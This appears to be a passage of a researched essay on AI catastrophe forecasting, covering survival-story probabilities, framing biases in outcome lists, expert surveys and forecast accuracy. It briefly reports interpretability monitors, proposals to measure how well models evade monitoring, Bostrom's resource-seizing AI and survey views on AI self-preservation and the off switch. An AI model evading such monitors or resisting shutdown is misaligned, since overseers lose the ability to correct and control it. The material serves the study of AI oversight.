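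Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people oversee the actions of AI agents within the company, what share of research AI performs, and how the company divides its computing power.

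Pachocki wants to tie the speed of AI development to progress in understanding and monitoring AI. As Kaplan explains, each company would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

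Either scheme would let development continue only as fast as oversight improves, rather than simply delaying it. This addresses what Cappelen and colleagues call equilibrium fluctuation, the danger that new abilities appear before anyone can control them. Both schemes work only if companies can tell when they have reached a milestone, and monitoring is becoming harder.

### Which horn the evidence favours

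A finding favours one horn over another only if it was more likely under that horn. Rapid progress would have been more surprising if AI had been close to a technical barrier than under any of the other outcomes, whether humanity later survives through a ban, alignment or oversight, or does not survive. The evidence therefore makes an early plateau less likely, but it does not favour any of the other outcomes over the rest.

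The estimated probability of doom can rise even when nobody has learned anything new about safety. The moderate optimist gives each of the four survival stories an even chance if the earlier ones fail, which puts the probability of doom at 6.25 per cent. Lowering only the chance of a technical plateau, from 50 to 20 per cent, raises it to 10 per cent. If the monitoring results also persuade the optimist to lower the chance of oversight from 50 to 30 per cent, it rises to 14 per cent.

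How far to lower the first number is a matter of judgement. Measurements can't rule out a plateau, but a plateau protects humanity only if AI levels off before it reaches extreme power. It would have to level off somewhere between what it can already do and what would make it dangerous, and each new record narrows that range. Nobody knows where extreme power falls on the Remote Labor Index or METR's scale of task lengths, so nobody can calculate how much of the range is left.

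How the alignment results should change someone's outlook depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought training never affects behaviour beyond the cases it covers has reason to be more hopeful after reading Kutasov and colleagues. Lindsey's results are a reason for less hope if the reader had assumed that a well-behaved chatbot has good character. Neither changes much for people who already expected mixed results. The letter and the talks mainly make a delay more likely, and a delay could end in any of the four ways to survive or in catastrophe.

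As Williams recounts, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". AI has now helped to prove it and has not taken over, so this much mathematical ability can exist without the power or the motive to do so.

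That observation and the absence of any existential catastrophe from AI up to December 2026 are both consistent with every horn of the trilemma, including catastrophe, because no horn implies that AI destroys humanity before it is able to. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the view that the systems of recent years were already extremely powerful and badly aligned, but hardly anyone in this debate held that view.

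## How people judge lists of possible outcomes

The record up to December 2026 leaves so much to judgement that two people can read it and give the same horns very different probabilities. Although a list of horns should help by making people state how confident they are in each one, the way it divides up the possibilities also affects the probabilities they give. Psychologists have found this effect since the 1970s, even when the list adds no information about the world.

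### A car that will not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to set out the ways a system can fail. As *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it, they asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch of a diagram would explain. One group of 93 students saw six named causes. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw only three of the six. Every diagram also had a branch for "all other problems", and the researchers warned in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover everything.

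Someone who sees a shortened diagram should add the share of the missing causes to "all other problems" and leave the shares of the remaining causes unchanged. The table shows the average answers in per cent.

| Cause | Full diagram | Starting, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | |
| Starting system | 19.5 | | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | |
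| Ignition system | 14.4 | | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | |
| Mischief | 5.1 | | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, if consistent with the full diagram | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

One group did not see starting, ignition and mischief on its list. These causes accounted for 39 percentage points, but the group raised "all other problems" by only 6.2 points, or 16 per cent of the missing share. The other group raised it by 28 per cent of the share missing from its list. People assigned the rest to the causes still listed, so the battery's share grew from 26 to 43 per cent without any new information about batteries.

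Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which slightly understates how well they did. The mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems" from 6.0 to 21.5 per cent, about 41 per cent of the increase needed to reach the consistent figure of 44.1 per cent. The groups of 13 and 16 mechanics were too small to prove much, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better, though still not enough.

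The experiment measured whether people's estimates were consistent, not whether they were accurate. Nobody counted how often real batteries fail, so the full diagram may have produced worse estimates than the short ones. The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports two results that matter for lists about AI. Adding detail to the diagram had only small effects, but showing one cause as two separate branches made people think it was more important.

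*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tests three of the possible reasons why people give the catch-all too little probability. The first is availability, since the missing causes may not come to mind. The second is ambiguity, since people may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see. The third is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Similarly, a reader of an AI trilemma who sees only "AI stops improving", "people make it safe" and "catastrophe" may never think of a balance of power between AI systems, may file it under "people make it safe", or may assume that experts would have listed it if it mattered.

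Dung argued that nobody can judge the probability of a catch-all without some idea of what it contains. The fault-tree results support this, and they suggest that people will probably give "anything else" too little weight and every named horn, including catastrophe, too much.

### Spelling out the parts

A theory from 1994 explains why naming a possibility makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, then

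judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge an event to be more likely when its description lists specific cases, because the list reminds them of cases they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more vivid. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same.

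In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a longer list, which added three diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 per cent. The average for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

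In another test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164. The outcomes lie along a single scale of time, so the doctors can hardly have forgotten the other three. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that drawing attention to an outcome can by itself raise the probability people give it.

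The excess disappears when there are only two options. One group of medical students gave the patient a 78 per cent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another gave him a 21 per cent chance of dying during it, for a total of 99 per cent. Listing more possibilities changes decisions as well as estimates. When a description of a feverish patient mentioned five possible diagnoses instead of just sinusitis, the share of students who would order a brain scan rose from 20 to 32 per cent.

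Spelling out the parts of an outcome can also lower estimates of its likelihood. In later experiments, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than a version that named only unlikely causes. A list of survival stories that began with rescue by aliens might therefore make survival look less plausible than the single word "survival" does.

### Equal shares

People who know little about a set of options tend to give each an equal probability, so their estimates depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with two versions of a question about the weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes or no, and so a starting point of one half. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day, and so a starting point of one seventh.

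Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, find the same bias when an analyst gives people a complete list of non-overlapping outcomes, the ideal form of a trilemma. They suggest that people start by giving each outcome an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses this as a weighted average of the equal probability and the person's evidence.

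In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. On the weather question, the average answer was 32 per cent with the two-way wording and 27 per cent with the seven-way wording. On another question, dividing the probability equally among the outcomes would give one half with the two-way wording and five sevenths with the seven-way wording. There, the seven-way wording raised the average from 57 to 67 per cent. The bias also appeared when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a letter recommending a job applicant, they gave the applicant a 60 per cent chance of an offer with the two-way wording and 48 per cent when the question suggested ten candidates.

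Most of the effects were smaller in the replication than in 2003, and a question about which company's share price would rise most showed no reliable effect. The bias also did not carry over to choices. In the original study, 23 per cent of people took a gamble worded in the two-way form and 11 per cent took it in the other form, compared with 21 and 24 per cent in the replication. The wording of a list may therefore change the probabilities people state without changing what they do, although Redelmeier and colleagues' brain-scan finding is evidence that it sometimes changes both.

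### What this means for lists about AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, so their results may not apply to the trilemma. If they do, dividing "humanity survives" into four stories should lower people's estimates of doom, and dividing "AI destroys humanity" into four routes should raise them.

Support theory and the equal-shares bias both predict that people will judge an outcome more likely when a list splits it into more named cases. Suppose someone sees 30 units of support for survival and 10 for doom, and so gives doom a probability of 25 per cent. If naming four survival stories raises the support for survival to 50, the probability of doom falls to 10/60, or 17 per cent. If the list instead names four routes to doom, such as a takeover, an engineered pandemic, a war and a slow collapse, and the support for doom rises to 20, its probability rises to 20/50, or 40 per cent.

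Suppose a person's evidence alone would put doom at 10 per cent, but the person gives 30 per cent of the weight to an even split among the listed outcomes. If the list contains only survival and doom, the person's estimate of doom is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 per cent. The estimate falls to 13 per cent if the list has four survival stories and doom, and rises to 31 per cent if it has survival and four routes to doom.

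The survival-story calculation is different because it asks about one story at a time, assuming the earlier ones have failed. Each question then has two answers, and a person with no idea will drift towards 50 per cent on each. Four such answers give a 6.25 per cent chance of doom, exactly the moderate optimist's figure. If the same person divided the probability equally among four stories and doom in a single list, the chance of doom would be 20 per cent. It would be 1.6 per cent with 50 per cent on each of Carlsmith's six premises, and 80 per cent with equal shares for survival and four routes to doom. The person knows nothing about AI in any of these cases, so an estimate close to the one that ignorance would produce in the same format may reflect the format more than any view about AI.

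This also affects Dung's advice to estimate both an upper and a lower bound on the risk. If the lower bound comes out higher than the upper bound, the cause could be how the outcomes were listed rather than a mistake about AI.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, this would mean listing routes to doom and routes to survival together. That would remove the most obvious imbalance, but someone would still have to decide how many routes of each kind to name. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper probabilities also move towards equal shares. Tversky and Koehler found smaller distortions when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. That may help a little,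 though the students in the fault-tree experiment were already counting delays out of 100. A survey could instead split its respondents randomly in half, give each half a different list and publish both results. This would at least show how much the list affected the estimates.

The units of the answer can matter even more. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

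### Where experts disagree

People who work on AI know more about it than students know about cars, but they disagree about it at least as much as students disagree about cars. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe by some date, a person needs to estimate the chance that extremely powerful AI will exist by then and the chance that, if it exists, it will cause a catastrophe by then. Experts who give different overall estimates may disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, or how dangerous it would be.

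*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that its users can switch off. People in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation. The table gives average agreement with five of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

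| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

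The groups differ on timing and capability, but among specific mechanisms, they disagree most about the off switch. They nearly agree that advanced AI will try to preserve itself. In terms of survival stories, academics and engineers are not much more hopeful than safety researchers about this obstacle to alignment, but much more hopeful about oversight.

The safety researchers' averages deserve caution. Each is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions, and most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from the fellowship that funded the work. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19 per cent agreed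 with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. One respondent complained that people overlook slow harm to society, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about safety. Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and found no clear change in their views. One short text is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that people are sceptical only because they haven't heard the arguments.

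Longer exposure to the other side has not closed the gap either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) forecast existential and other catastrophic risks. The tournament rewarded them for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy, as Hadshar and the institute explain. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved much towards the other. The two groups were far closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40.

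The question about a thousand years covered a longer period and also more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. Each change could explain part of the agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that respondents disagree only about timing.

Disagreement about whether extremely powerful AI will arrive can hardly explain the gap for 2100. If the concerned group puts the overall risk at 20 per cent, it must put the risk at 20 per cent or more if such AI arrives. Sceptics who agreed with that conditional figure could reach an overall risk of 0.12 per cent only by giving such AI at most a 0.6 per cent chance of arriving this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gives AGI an 80 per cent chance by 2100. These superforecasters are not the same people as the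 sceptics, and AGI as the institute defines it need not be able to threaten humanity. Still, 0.6 and 80 per cent are so far apart that most of the disagreement is probably about how dangerous powerful AI would be, or how long any harm would take.

### Dates that depend on an "if"

The June 2026 update comes from a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AGI here means affordable AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, and the experts give a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. But the experts give an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century, so their overall chances are roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent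 by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Their views therefore imply that AGI probably won't arrive by 2050, even though the headline date is 2050.

The panel also shows that a group can expect less of AI and still be more worried about it. The public predicts a smaller effect on society than experts or superforecasters do, but only 42 per cent of the public expect AI to have a good overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of superforecasters.

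Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation between forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to the uncertainty of each expert. A single median doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is.

A list of options also caused trouble in a 2025 question to this panel, which asked members what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and there was no option for anything slower. A co-author of the report, not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" covered slower progress. The institute did correct its description of the answers, which had presented the predicted share of votes for each scenario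 as the scenario's probability.

### Who underestimated AI

Capability forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of doom, because some of them can be tested within a few years. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

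Other results also show errors in the direction Todd describes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. That doesn't refute the forecast, but if the experts spread the 60 per cent evenly over the years, they gave each year only about 4 per cent.

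Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with results on several benchmarks. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7. They did worse on simple computer tasks, where they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6, and on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where their prediction was 20 points too low. Forecasters can therefore accurately predict near-term results on a particular test, but how accurate they seem overall depends partly on which predictions one scores.

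Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts did. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' median date.

People who have underestimated AI have reason to lower their probability of a technical plateau, but little reason to change their estimate of the danger if AI becomes extremely powerful. Suppose a sceptic gives extremely powerful AI a 20 per cent chance of existing by 2050 and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The overall chance of such a catastrophe is 1 per cent. Someone more worried, with figures of 60 and 40 per cent, gets 24 per cent. If the sceptic accepts the 60 per cent figure, their total rises only to 3 per cent, leaving 21 of the original 23 percentage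 points between them. Scoring past forecasts can't yet show who is right about the remaining difference, because both people expected no catastrophe by December 2026.
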